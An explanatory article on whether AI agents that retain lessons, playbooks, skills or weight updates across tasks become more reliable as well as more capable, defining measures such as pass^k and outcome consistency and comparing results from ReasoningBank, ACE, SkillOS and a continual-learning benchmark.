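# Do AI agents that learn across tasks become more reliable as well as more capable?

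## What it means for an agent to learn across tasks, and for it to be reliable

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools by software called a harness. The model reads a goal, chooses an action (a web search, a shell command, a change to a database), reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the job or runs out of budget. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A change to the harness can therefore make an agent better or worse even if the model stays the same.

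The model draws on two stores of information. Its weights, which are numbers set during training, hold what it learned before starting the job. Its context window holds the text it can currently read, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its tool calls. The window has a limited size, and in the simplest arrangement the harness opens an empty one for each new task. If an agent learns during its first task that a company's database lists electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars, it then has to find this out again during the second. This example comes from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which includes a test built around a deliberately confusing database of this kind.

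### Learning within a task and learning across tasks

Agents often correct themselves without learning anything lasting. When a command fails, for example, the error message enters the agent's context window and the agent tries a different command. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls this "intra-test-time" adaptation and contrasts it with "inter-test-time" adaptation, in which an agent extracts something from a finished task and uses it on later ones. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between improvement within an episode and across episodes.

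Learning across tasks means any change, kept after a task ends, that affects how the agent does later tasks. The mechanism doesn't matter. A text file of notes counts if the harness loads it at the start of the next task, even though the model itself is unchanged. Gao and colleagues describe a method in which an agent spots a case it is unsure about, writes itself one training example, updates its weights on that example, and then resets them. This doesn't count, because the next task gets no benefit from the update.

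*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of linked professional assignments, puts this in a single formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the harness keeps outside the weights (notes, saved procedures, past cases), and e for the experience from recent work, including any feedback. The update procedure U takes the old θ and s, together with e, and produces a new θ and s. In many agent systems the weights stay frozen and only s changes. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file named CLAUDE.md before each conversation, and whatever a user or the agent has written there shapes the work that follows.

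The formula doesn't guarantee that the new s is better than the old one. A note that is wrong, or that became outdated when someone migrated the database, is also a kept change that affects later tasks. The natural way to test whether learning helps is to run the same agent with and without what it kept from earlier tasks. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave agents a series of machine-learning problems. In the stateful runs, the agent kept one session and workspace throughout, with its old conversation, files and results. In the stateless runs, it got a new session and a clean workspace for every problem. The model, tasks and time limits were otherwise the same, so a difference in results points to what the agent carried over. Asawa and colleagues call the stateful score minus the stateless score the gain.

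### The claim under test

People who build with these systems claim much more than that notes can help. Every's *My AI Had Already Fixed the Code Before I Saw It* (2025), an engineer's account of three months building an email assistant, describes a development system in which "each iteration makes the next one faster, safer, and better". Yan writes in *How to Work and Compound with AI*, a practitioner's guide, that each correction updates a configuration file and so reduces future errors. Google and Microsoft are also researching how to turn records of finished work into material that later agents can use, Shivam reports in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*.

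Each task an agent completes is supposed to help it get more later tasks right, finish them in less time or for less money, and make fewer errors. These three claims need separate evidence.

The last of these, "less error-prone", is ambiguous. If it means only that a smaller share of tasks fails, it repeats the claim that more of them succeed. It adds something new only if it describes how failures are distributed: whether the agent succeeds again on a task it has already done correctly, whether it fails at tasks it used to handle, and how much damage its failures do. Anthropic recommends separate test suites for this reason. Capability tests start with tasks the agent mostly fails. Regression tests use tasks the agent already handles, and their pass rate should stay near 100%, so any drop is a warning that a change has broken something.

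### Capability and reliability

Capability, in what follows, means the success rate: the average share of tasks that the agent does correctly. Reliability is harder to pin down. Reliability engineers define it as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain why that definition does not carry over directly to agents. It presupposes a clear idea of failure, but an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. It also presupposes a known range of demands and conditions, whereas an agent may meet any web page, any tool and any phrasing of a request. Their substitute, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, has four dimensions:

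- Consistency: the agent behaves the same way when someone runs the same task again under the same conditions.
- Robustness: the agent still performs when a tool times out, a data format changes or a user rewords the request.
- Predictability: the agent's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, so people know when to check its work.
- Bounded severity: when the agent does fail, the harm stays small. (The Princeton group calls this dimension safety, in a deliberately narrow sense.)

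The group calls this a working scheme for measurement and concedes that other decompositions are possible. It also warns that more consistency is not always better, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one. Consistency is clearly desirable for work with a right answer, and it is the dimension with the cleanest mathematics, but measuring it takes repeated runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) says that popular benchmarks that score a single attempt per task cannot measure reliability at all, however useful they have been for improving capability.

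### Measuring repeated success

Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds on a given task in one attempt. It varies from task to task, and its average over tasks is the success rate, m. Two standard measures are based on k independent attempts at each task.

pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks. For one task it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and it rises with k. It suits work where someone can generate many candidates and keep the one that passes a check, as with code that has a good test suite.

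pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. For one task it equals p^k, and it falls with k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, where the thousandth customer with a refund request deserves the same correct answer as the first. The fall can be steep. As Anthropic works it out, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time.

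A third measure, outcome consistency, ignores whether the agent is any good and looks only at whether its runs of one task end alike. Rabanser and colleagues define it as

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

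These measures can distinguish between agents with the same overall success rate. For example, agent A might succeed 80% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency C | 0.36 | 1 |

A benchmark that runs each task once gives both agents the same expected score. But agent B's owner can find the tasks it cannot do, send them to a person and trust the agent with everything else. Agent A's owner cannot sort tasks this way, because the agent may fail any task today and succeed at it tomorrow. If an easy and trustworthy check can recognise a correct result, agent A has an advantage, because five attempts will almost always produce one. Without such a check, agent B is the better one to deploy.

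For any agent with success rate m, pass^k lies between m^k and m. Agent A is at the lower limit and agent B is at the upper one. The upper limit holds because p^k never exceeds p when p is between 0 and 1, so the average of p^k cannot exceed m. The lower limit holds because p^k is a convex function of p, so spreading the p's out around a fixed average can only increase the average of p^k. That average is therefore smallest when every task has the same p. By the same reasoning, C lies between (2m − 1)² and 1.

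| Success rate m | Possible range of pass^5 | Possible range of C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 to 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.33 to 0.80 | 0.36 to 1 |
| 95% | 0.77 to 0.95 | 0.81 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 1 |

An agent's success rate is a poor guide to its repeatability in the middle of the scale, but near the top it almost determines it. Rabanser and colleagues consider a related objection, that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway, so nobody needs a second measure. They accept this in the limit of perfect accuracy but call it practically vacuous below that, since agents are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks and researchers keep making the benchmarks harder. That seems right for benchmarks, but the objection has some force for an agent that does one narrow job thousands of times, where nobody makes the tasks harder on purpose and learning might bring the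 success rate close to 100%.

Short of that, learning could move capability and reliability in opposite directions. Suppose agent B learns lessons that help with the tasks it always fails but disrupt the ones it always completes, and ends up succeeding 90% of the time on every task. Its success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but its pass^5 falls from 0.80 to 0.59. Its pass^5 would be guaranteed to rise only if its success rate exceeded about 95.6%. Similarly, if an agent improves from 10% to 50% on every task, C drops from 0.64 to 0, because the agent used to fail nearly every time and now fails half the time. C alone can therefore fall when an agent improves, and pass^k alone mixes repeatability with capability. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, addresses the mixing by dividing pass^k by the single-attempt success rate. With k at 5, that ratio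 is 0.41 for agent A and 1 for agent B before it learns.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, completed about 61% of retail service tasks on a single attempt but had a pass^8 of only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. So GPT-4o succeeded quite reliably on some tasks, and only sometimes or almost never on others.

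Researchers have to estimate p from a sample of runs, and small samples distort these measures. At Every, the engineer ran a test of a new "frustration detector" ten times, and it passed four times. After the agent studied the failures and revised its prompt, the test passed nine times out of ten. Plugging 0.9 into the formula gives a pass^5 of 0.59, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average. The unbiased estimate from Yao and colleagues divides the number of ways to pick five runs from the nine successes by the number of ways to pick five from all ten, which gives 0.50. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) had set out the same kind of correction for pass@k, where the naive formula gives estimates that are too low. Outcome consistency is also biased. With five runs per task, a coin flip scores about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

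The detector improved within a task, through repeated work on one test. Every's engineer then saved the workflow in CLAUDE.md for the next job of that kind. The question here is whether that next job goes more dependably. To test this, the tester has to freeze the memory store and run all k attempts from the same copy, because the attempts are not independent if the agent keeps taking notes between them. Ideally, the tester also repeats the whole learning history, since a different order of tasks may produce different notes.

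### What "compound" means, and three curves to watch

The core principle of Every's *Compound Engineering* is that each unit of engineering work must make later units easier. The word "compound" suggests something stronger, that each gain enlarges later gains, as when interest earns interest. An agent whose success rate goes from 50% to 55%, 60% and 65% over successive blocks of tasks is compounding in the loose sense that its gains accumulate. A rise from 50% to 52%, 56% and 64% fits the strict sense, but only if the earlier gains caused the later ones to grow, since easier tasks or a model upgrade could produce the same numbers. Strict compounding in a success rate must eventually stop because the rate can't exceed 100%.

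Adding task knowledge changes s, the notes. *Continual Learning Exam* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for retained changes that improve how later improvements are made, such as a better procedure for checking lessons before saving them. Such a change alters U itself and is the most direct route to strict compounding. The paper describes current systems such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as still relying on memory workflows that people defined in advance, though within these the agent has begun to choose what to keep. On that description, loose compounding is the more natural expectation, and strict compounding needs separate evidence.

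The relevant evidence is how success rate, pass^k and resource use per task change as the agent completes more tasks. Resource use can be measured in money, time or tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write, and by which providers usually charge), as long as the unit stays the same throughout. The comparison with a stateless twin matters for all three measures, because a run of easy tasks would improve them even if the agent learned nothing.

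The curves need not move together. Qin and colleagues scored solutions on a 100-point scale and found that their stateful agents led the stateless ones by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the allotted time. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Experience helped the agents reach good solutions sooner but barely improved their final scores. The experiment doesn't measure pass^k. Repeating the full benchmark was expensive, so for four of the five agents each comparison rests on a single pair of runs.

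## How a finished task becomes a lesson that a later task uses

The stateful agents that Qin and colleagues tested kept their whole working history. Most systems built for learning across tasks instead condense a finished task into a short lesson and give it to the agent when a similar task comes up. This takes six steps: record the trajectory, judge whether the run succeeded, distil a lesson from it, store the lesson, retrieve it for a new task and apply it. In the formula (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e), the trajectory and the judgment of success are the experience e, distilling and storing make up the update U, and retrieval selects the part of s that the agent sees.

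### The six steps in one example

Suppose a bookshop has a web agent that answers questions about its orders. The manager asks how many orders came from Norway in March. The agent opens the orders page, filters by country, counts seven March orders on the screen and answers "seven". But the screen showed only the first of three pages of results, and the right answer is nineteen.

The harness records the run as a trajectory, an ordered list of what the agent saw on the website, how it reasoned and what it did. Web pages are long, so some systems abridge them. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a memory system for web and coding agents that replaces the pages in the trajectory with the agent's own written reasoning about them. This saves space but can lose the evidence of a mistake. For example, the bookshop agent mentions seven March orders in its reasoning but leaves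 out the "page 1 of 3" at the foot of the table.

A grader then marks the run a success or failure, based on the request, the trajectory, the answer and usually the final state of the page. The grader can be a test, such as a test suite for code, or a person, such as a programmer correcting a coding agent. The manager's question comes with neither, so ReasoningBank has the model that did the task grade its own run. The grading instructions are fairly specific. For instance, if the user wanted the most-searched products, the agent should have sorted the list by number of searches before answering. Even so, when Gemini 2.5 Flash graded runs on the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark built on mock websites, its grades matched the benchmark's only 72.7% of the time. In the bookshop example, the final screen shows "page 1 of 3", so the grader marks the run a failure. If it had accepted the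 answer, the agent would have learned to count whatever is on the screen.

A model then turns the trajectory and the verdict into a lesson. ReasoningBank gives it one of two sets of instructions: explain why a success worked, or find the cause of a failure and describe how to prevent it. For the Norwegian orders the model might write:

- Title: Check that a list is complete before counting
- Description: A results page may show only some of the matching records.
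- Content: Apply every filter first, including dates. Then look for a page count or a total near the table. If there is more than one page, show more rows per page or go through all the pages before counting.

When a model distills a lesson from a task, it can attribute the result to the wrong step. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) describe this as the credit assignment problem in *Reflexion*. A long run yields a single verdict, and the model has to work out which action was responsible.

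The lesson can also be too narrow to reuse easily, such as "Orders from Norway fill three pages", or too vague to change anything, such as "be careful when counting". ReasoningBank is designed to produce lessons that are not tied to particular websites or requests. It would therefore probably drop a fact such as "this database lists electronics prices in cents", although an agent that works for one company needs such facts. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the drift towards short, generic instructions "brevity bias". It cites earlier work on test-writing prompts, in which repeated optimisation kept producing lines like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

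Storing updates the memory store with the new lesson. The easiest way is to add the lesson at the end, and ReasoningBank does this without any pruning. Duplicates and contradictions can pile up unless a later consolidation removes them. Having a model rewrite the whole store after every task keeps it tidy but is riskier, because a single rewrite can lose most of the store's contents. Zhang and colleagues saw this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates, the store held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shrank the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

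In July the manager asks how many customers in Denmark returned an item in June. The harness now has to find useful lessons using only the new request. ReasoningBank turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the past task with the closest embedding. The search compares the new request with past tasks, not with the wording of the lessons. Both of the manager's questions ask for a count of records from one country in one month, so they are easy to match. A request to email every newsletter subscriber in Denmark needs the same lesson about incomplete lists, but its embedding may be closer to that of an old task about writing newsletters, in which case the agent never sees the lesson.

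Retrieving more lessons does not necessarily help. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory and 49.7% of the time with lessons from the single most similar past task. With lessons from two, three and four past tasks, its success rate fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the extra lessons introduce conflicts or noise.

The harness applies a lesson by pasting it into the agent's instructions. This time the agent filters the returns by country and date, sees that there are two pages, displays a hundred rows at once and counts correctly. An agent can also ignore a lesson or overuse it, for example by looking for more pages of a list that clearly has only three entries. ReasoningBank tells the agent to discuss at each step whether each lesson is relevant.

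Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, separately tested when to give agents stored experience. Across four existing memory systems and seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they supplied it once at the start, at every step, or only when the agent asked for it by writing a special marker. Supplying it on request worked best in nearly all settings. Withholding it when agents asked lowered their performance, and supplying it at random moments did not bring comparable gains.

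The harness also records the Danish task, and the loop starts again. The old lesson changed what the agent did, so it also influences the trajectories that the agent draws new lessons from.

### ReasoningBank as an algorithm

ReasoningBank starts with an empty store and receives tasks one at a time, with no correct answers supplied. For each task it does the following:

1. Compute the embedding of the request.
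2. Compare it with the embeddings of all stored requests and select the k most similar past tasks. The default is k = 1.
3. Add the title and content of every lesson from those tasks to the agent's instructions.
4. Run the agent until it decides to stop or reaches a limit, which is 30 steps on WebArena.
5. Ask the same model to label the run a success or a failure.
6. Ask the same model to write at most three lessons, using the instructions for successes or those for failures.
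7. Append the request, the trajectory and the lessons to the store, and save the embedding for later searches.

Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The researchers set it to 0.7 for the agent's actions in step 4, to 0 for the verdict in step 5, which makes the verdict nearly repeatable, and to 1.0 for writing lessons in step 6. If someone ran the same series of tasks twice, the two stores would therefore differ, and so might the agent's later behaviour. A stateless agent also varies from run to run, but it doesn't have this additional source of variation.

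The main novelty is that the agent learns from failures as well as successes. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a success rate of 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both. In a version that uses more compute, the agent attempts each task five times with its current lessons, and the model compares the attempts to find what the good ones have in common. This doesn't require judging whether any single run succeeded. Across all of WebArena, this version raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 48.8% to 51.8% and cut the average number of steps from 8.3 to 7.9.

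### Stored histories, and the designs of 2023 and 2024

An agent can also keep its earlier work in its context window without adding verdicts or lessons. This avoids losing details in a summary, but the window fills up and the agent has to find the useful parts itself. The closest result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave DeepSeek-V3.1 as many worked training examples as would fit in its context window. Its average AppWorld score rose from 42.4 to 46.0. Synapse, an earlier system, saves whole trajectories and retrieves those similar to the current task. When Ouyang and colleagues tested that approach with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate on WebArena rose from 40.5% to 42.1%.

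Reflexion, from March 2023, replaced the raw record with a written reflection. After a failed attempt, a model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and the agent tries again with up to three of these explanations in its context. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as chilling a tomato in the fridge, an agent based on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without reflecting. The agent reflected whenever it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions.

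That figure counts a task as solved once any attempt succeeds, so it resembles pass@k more than a single-attempt success rate. Reflexion also learns only within a task, because its reflections help only with further attempts at that same task. Its lasting contribution was evidence that distilling attempts into reflections helps. On question answering with the source text supplied, reflecting added 8 points over keeping only the latest trajectory in context.

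In *ExpeL* (2023), an agent gathers experience on a set of training tasks, extracts general insights as text, and reads those insights while doing other tasks, with no change to its weights. All the insights fit in the context window, but the paper says an agent that kept learning for longer would probably need a retrieval step.

*Voyager* (2023) stored code instead. Its agent plays the video game Minecraft, and each skill is a program that controls the player's character. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up that adds vision, one component of the original design proposes tasks, another writes JavaScript to carry them out, and a critic checks the result. The critic catches both practical failures, such as too little iron for an iron sword, and impossible goals, such as a copper sword, which the game doesn't have. Only successful programs enter the skill library, and later programs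 can build on them. *Voyager* claims that this "compounds the agent's abilities rapidly". Code has an advantage in consistency, because a program runs the same instructions every time, whereas a model reinterprets a written note on each run. However, the model still chooses which program to run, and the program may meet a situation in which it was never tested.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM; Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea of reusable procedures to websites. A model extracts common routines, called workflows, from runs that a model has judged successful. It replaces particulars with slots, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". A workflow consists of a short description and a series of steps, each with a summary of the page, the reasoning and the action. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. For example, after learning to find a place by name on a map site, the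 agent extended that routine to look up the place's zip code. Most of the improvement on the map site came within the first 40 or so tasks.

With GPT-4, AWM completed 35.5% of WebArena tasks, against 23.5% for the best published agent without human-written site knowledge, which also read each page's raw code. A version of that agent that saw pages in the same form as AWM completed 15.0% and averaged 7.9 steps per task, compared with 5.9 for AWM. Many WebArena tasks share templates, so an agent could improve just by recognising near-copies. To check for this, Wang and colleagues picked one task per template, and AWM still led by 33.2% to 20.5%.

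### An edited playbook

Zhang and colleagues designed Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) to address brevity bias and rewrites that destroy the store. It keeps a long playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One part of the system does the task, a second reads the trajectory and works out lessons, and a third writes them up as small additions or corrections. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook without a model, so an update cannot wipe out unrelated entries, and a fact about prices in cents could stay there indefinitely. The system removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

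ACE needs no correct answers on AppWorld, because the agent can see whether its code ran. DeepSeek-V3.1's average score rose from 42.4 to 56.1 when it learned this way as it worked, and to 59.5 when it had also practised on training tasks beforehand. The average combines two measures: the share of individual tasks completed, and the share of scenarios (groups of related tasks) in which the agent completed every task. After practice alone, without correct answers, task completion on the standard test set rose from 63.7% to 75.0% and scenario completion from 42.9% to 64.3%. Scenario completion is stricter and similar in form to pass^k, but the tasks within a scenario differ, so it tests robustness to variation rather than repeatability. Part of its rise also follows automatically from the rise in task completion.

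The results were more mixed on financial documents, where the agent cannot run anything to check its answer. Learning as it went along, without being given correct answers, ACE raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5% on a calculation benchmark but lowered it from 70.7% to 67.3% on a labelling benchmark.

ACE always uses the same procedure to write its playbook. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor that also improves the procedure, so it changes U as well as s. The paper reports that the successor reached higher accuracy than ACE on training tasks with 4.8 times fewer practice runs. These figures measure how efficiently the system learns and do not test for strict compounding.

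### Training the weights and the curator

The designs described so far leave the model's weights frozen. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides agent memory into external stores and memory inside the model, which includes the weights. A lesson in the weights takes up no room in the context window and needs no retrieval, but nobody can delete a single bad lesson from the weights as they can delete an entry from a playbook.

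The usual way to put experience into an agent's weights is reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to a reward more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, the environment scores each attempt, and training reinforces the actions from the above-average attempts. With pass-or-fail scoring, if all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is above average and the agent learns nothing from that task. It therefore learns only from tasks that it passes on some attempts and fails on others, which should make its successes more repeatable, at least on tasks like those it practised.

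Training can greatly improve a small model's success rate. In *SkillRL*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a 14.8% success rate on ALFWorld for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, and they quote earlier results in which the model reached 77.6% after training with GRPO. Their system adds a skill library to the training. A teacher model, OpenAI's o3, reads successful and failed runs and writes short skills, each with a name, a principle and a note on when to use it. The agent's instructions always include the general skills, and the harness retrieves up to six more for the type of task.

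Xia and colleagues argue that an untrained model benefits little from being given skills, so they first fine-tune it on examples, written by o3, of how to use them. They then train it with GRPO, and after each round of validation o3 writes new skills for the types of task where the agent still does badly. The agent scored 89.9%, which is 12.3 points higher than with GRPO alone, but that gain combines the effect of the skill library with the effect of help from a much stronger model. The agent also learns through repeated practice before deployment rather than from each job it does for a user.

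SkillOS trains a different part of the system. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, freeze the agent that does the tasks and train a second model, the curator, to look after its skill library by inserting, updating and deleting skills. The difficulty is that nobody can tell whether an edit was good until later tasks succeed or fail. They therefore train the curator on groups of related tasks and reward it for what happens after its edits:

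reward = success rate on all tasks in the group after the first + share of valid edits + 0.1 × quality rating + 0.05 × brevity

Another model supplies the quality rating. Early in training, the curator mostly added skills. Over time it revised old ones more often, but it rarely deleted any. On ALFWorld, with Qwen3-8B doing the tasks, the trained curator (also Qwen3-8B) raised success from 47.9% to 61.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, raised it to only 50.7% when used as a curator without this training. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the skills Gemini wrote did not suit the weaker model that used them.

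The SkillOS paper reports three runs of each test, which give a first hint about consistency. For all three models, the overall success rate on ALFWorld varied more between runs with SkillOS than without memory. The standard deviation was 4.6 points with SkillOS and 1.2 without memory for Qwen3-8B, 5.7 and 2.5 for Qwen3-32B, and 3.1 and 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Online shopping tasks showed smaller differences in the same direction, but average accuracy on mathematics and science questions varied less with SkillOS. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and the spread of an overall score is not the same as inconsistency on individual tasks. Still, one would expect a wider spread if each run builds its own library.

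### The reported figures side by side

The figures below are average success rates unless a row notes otherwise, and none is a pass^k score. A step is one cycle of reading the situation and acting, and a dash means the row has no step figure. The rows can't be used to rank the designs because the models and benchmarks differ too much. For example, AWM's gain shrank to between −0.9 and +3.6 points when Ouyang and colleagues reran it with newer models. None of the designs relied on a person to judge success in these experiments.

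| Design and source of figures | What it stores | Who judges success | Model and benchmark | Success (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Zhang and colleagues | Worked examples | Correct answers supplied | DeepSeek-V3.1, AppWorld | 42.4 → 46.0 (average score) | – |
| Synapse, rerun by Ouyang and colleagues | Whole trajectories | The model itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash, WebArena | 40.5 → 42.1 | 9.7 → 9.2 |
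| Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues | Up to three reflections | A hand-written rule | GPT-3, ALFWorld | 97 within 12 rounds, 22 points above plain retrying | – |
| AWM, Wang and colleagues | Workflows from successes | A model | GPT-4, WebArena | 15.0 → 35.5 (23.5 for the best earlier agent) | 7.9 → 5.9 |
| ReasoningBank, Ouyang and colleagues | Strategies from successes and failures | The model itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash, WebArena | 40.5 → 48.8 | 9.7 → 8.3 |
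| ReasoningBank | Same | Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebArena | 46.7 → 53.9 | 8.8 → 7.4 |
| ReasoningBank | Same | Same | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena | 41.7 → 46.3 | 8.0 → 7.3 |
| ReasoningBank | Same | Same | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 34.2 → 38.8 | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| ReasoningBank | Same | Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 54.0 → 57.4 | 21.1 → 19.8 |
| ACE, Zhang and colleagues | An edited playbook | Results of running the code | DeepSeek-V3.1, AppWorld | 42.4 → 56.1 (average score) | – |
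| GRPO, quoted by Xia and colleagues | Changes to the weights | The benchmark's reward | Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 14.8 → 77.6 | – |
| SkillRL, Xia and colleagues | Skills and changes to the weights | The benchmark's reward | Qwen2.5-7B, with o3 as teacher, ALFWorld | 14.8 → 89.9 | – |
| SkillOS, Ouyang and colleagues | Skills edited by a trained curator | The model itself | Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 47.9 → 61.2 | 21.1 → 18.9 |
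| SkillOS | Same | Same | Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 54.5 → 68.6 | 20.3 → 17.3 |
| SkillOS | Same | Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ALFWorld | 66.4 → 80.2 | 17.7 → 14.8 |

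## Whether stored experience raises success on later tasks

ReasoningBank, ACE and SkillOS all raised success rates in their designers' own experiments, mostly on benchmarks built to test agents one task at a time. In 2026, several groups built benchmarks to test learning across tasks. On these, stored experience sometimes raises scores a great deal, often makes little difference and sometimes lowers them.

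A rising score may only mean that the later tasks are easier, and a high score doesn't prove learning either. As Asawa and colleagues point out, a strong model can do well on every task without learning anything, while a weaker one can learn a lot and still finish behind. Their Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench), published in June 2026, therefore reports each system's gain over its own stateless score as well as the score itself. On problem t the gain is

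g_t = r_t(stateful) − r_t(stateless)

where r_t is the reward for that problem. An easy problem raises both terms, so its easiness cancels out.

CL-Bench measures reward in different units in different domains, including poker winnings and forecasting accuracy. To average across them, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (R_stateful − R_stateless) / (R_max − R_stateless)

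Here R is the average reward over the whole sequence and R_max is the highest possible reward. On the database task, for example, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 without state and 0.551 with it, out of a maximum of 1. The gain is 0.346, and the normalized gain is 0.346 / (1 − 0.205), or 43.6%.

Agents usually cannot achieve a normalized gain of 100%. On the database task, the agent would have to answer all 40 questions correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question about a database it has never seen. A large gain can also come from a poor baseline. On CL-Bench's disease task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems tested and the worst final score. It would have scored higher by giving every patient group the study's overall survival rate. Gain measures learning, so someone choosing an agent also needs to know the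 final score.

### Six domains with something to discover

Each CL-Bench domain is a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. The agent can't know this structure from its training and isn't told about it, but can infer it from earlier problems. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help.

| Domain | Problems | What an agent can learn | Reward | Systems with a positive gain (of 12) |
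|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including those now silent | Overlap between reported and true occupied spectrum | 12 |
| Database questions | 40 | The layout and quirks of the tables | Share of the query budget saved, if the answer is correct | 12 |
| Sales forecasting | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Forecast accuracy | 12 |
| Software repair | 19 | Where things are in two codebases | Steps saved, if the fix works | 8 |
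| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three opponents | Average profit per hand | 7 |
| Disease studies | 20 | How patients' traits relate to survival | Improvement over a flat average | 5 |

The sequences also change partway through. The sharpest change comes after question 20 on the database task, when a migration makes some of the agent's knowledge out of date. For example, the electronics table gains a column of updated prices but keeps the old price column. A query based on an old note still runs and returns a plausible but outdated price, without an error. In poker, a new opponent replaces the current one, and earlier opponents sometimes return, so an old lesson can become useful again. In the spectrum, sales and disease tasks, the underlying facts stay the same, but the agent sees a different part of them.

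Asawa and colleagues tested five models in several memory setups. "Full context" retains the entire conversation, and with a notepad the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE edits a playbook entry by entry. Claude Code and Codex each keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows. The researchers ran every system except Codex through each sequence five times and shuffled the problems within each stage where the task allowed. They ran the stateless baseline only once per system and task.

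| System | Model | Normalized gain, June 2026 paper | Gain, leaderboard of 25 November 2026 | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $49.6 |
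| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 15.5% | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 8.1% | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15.2 |

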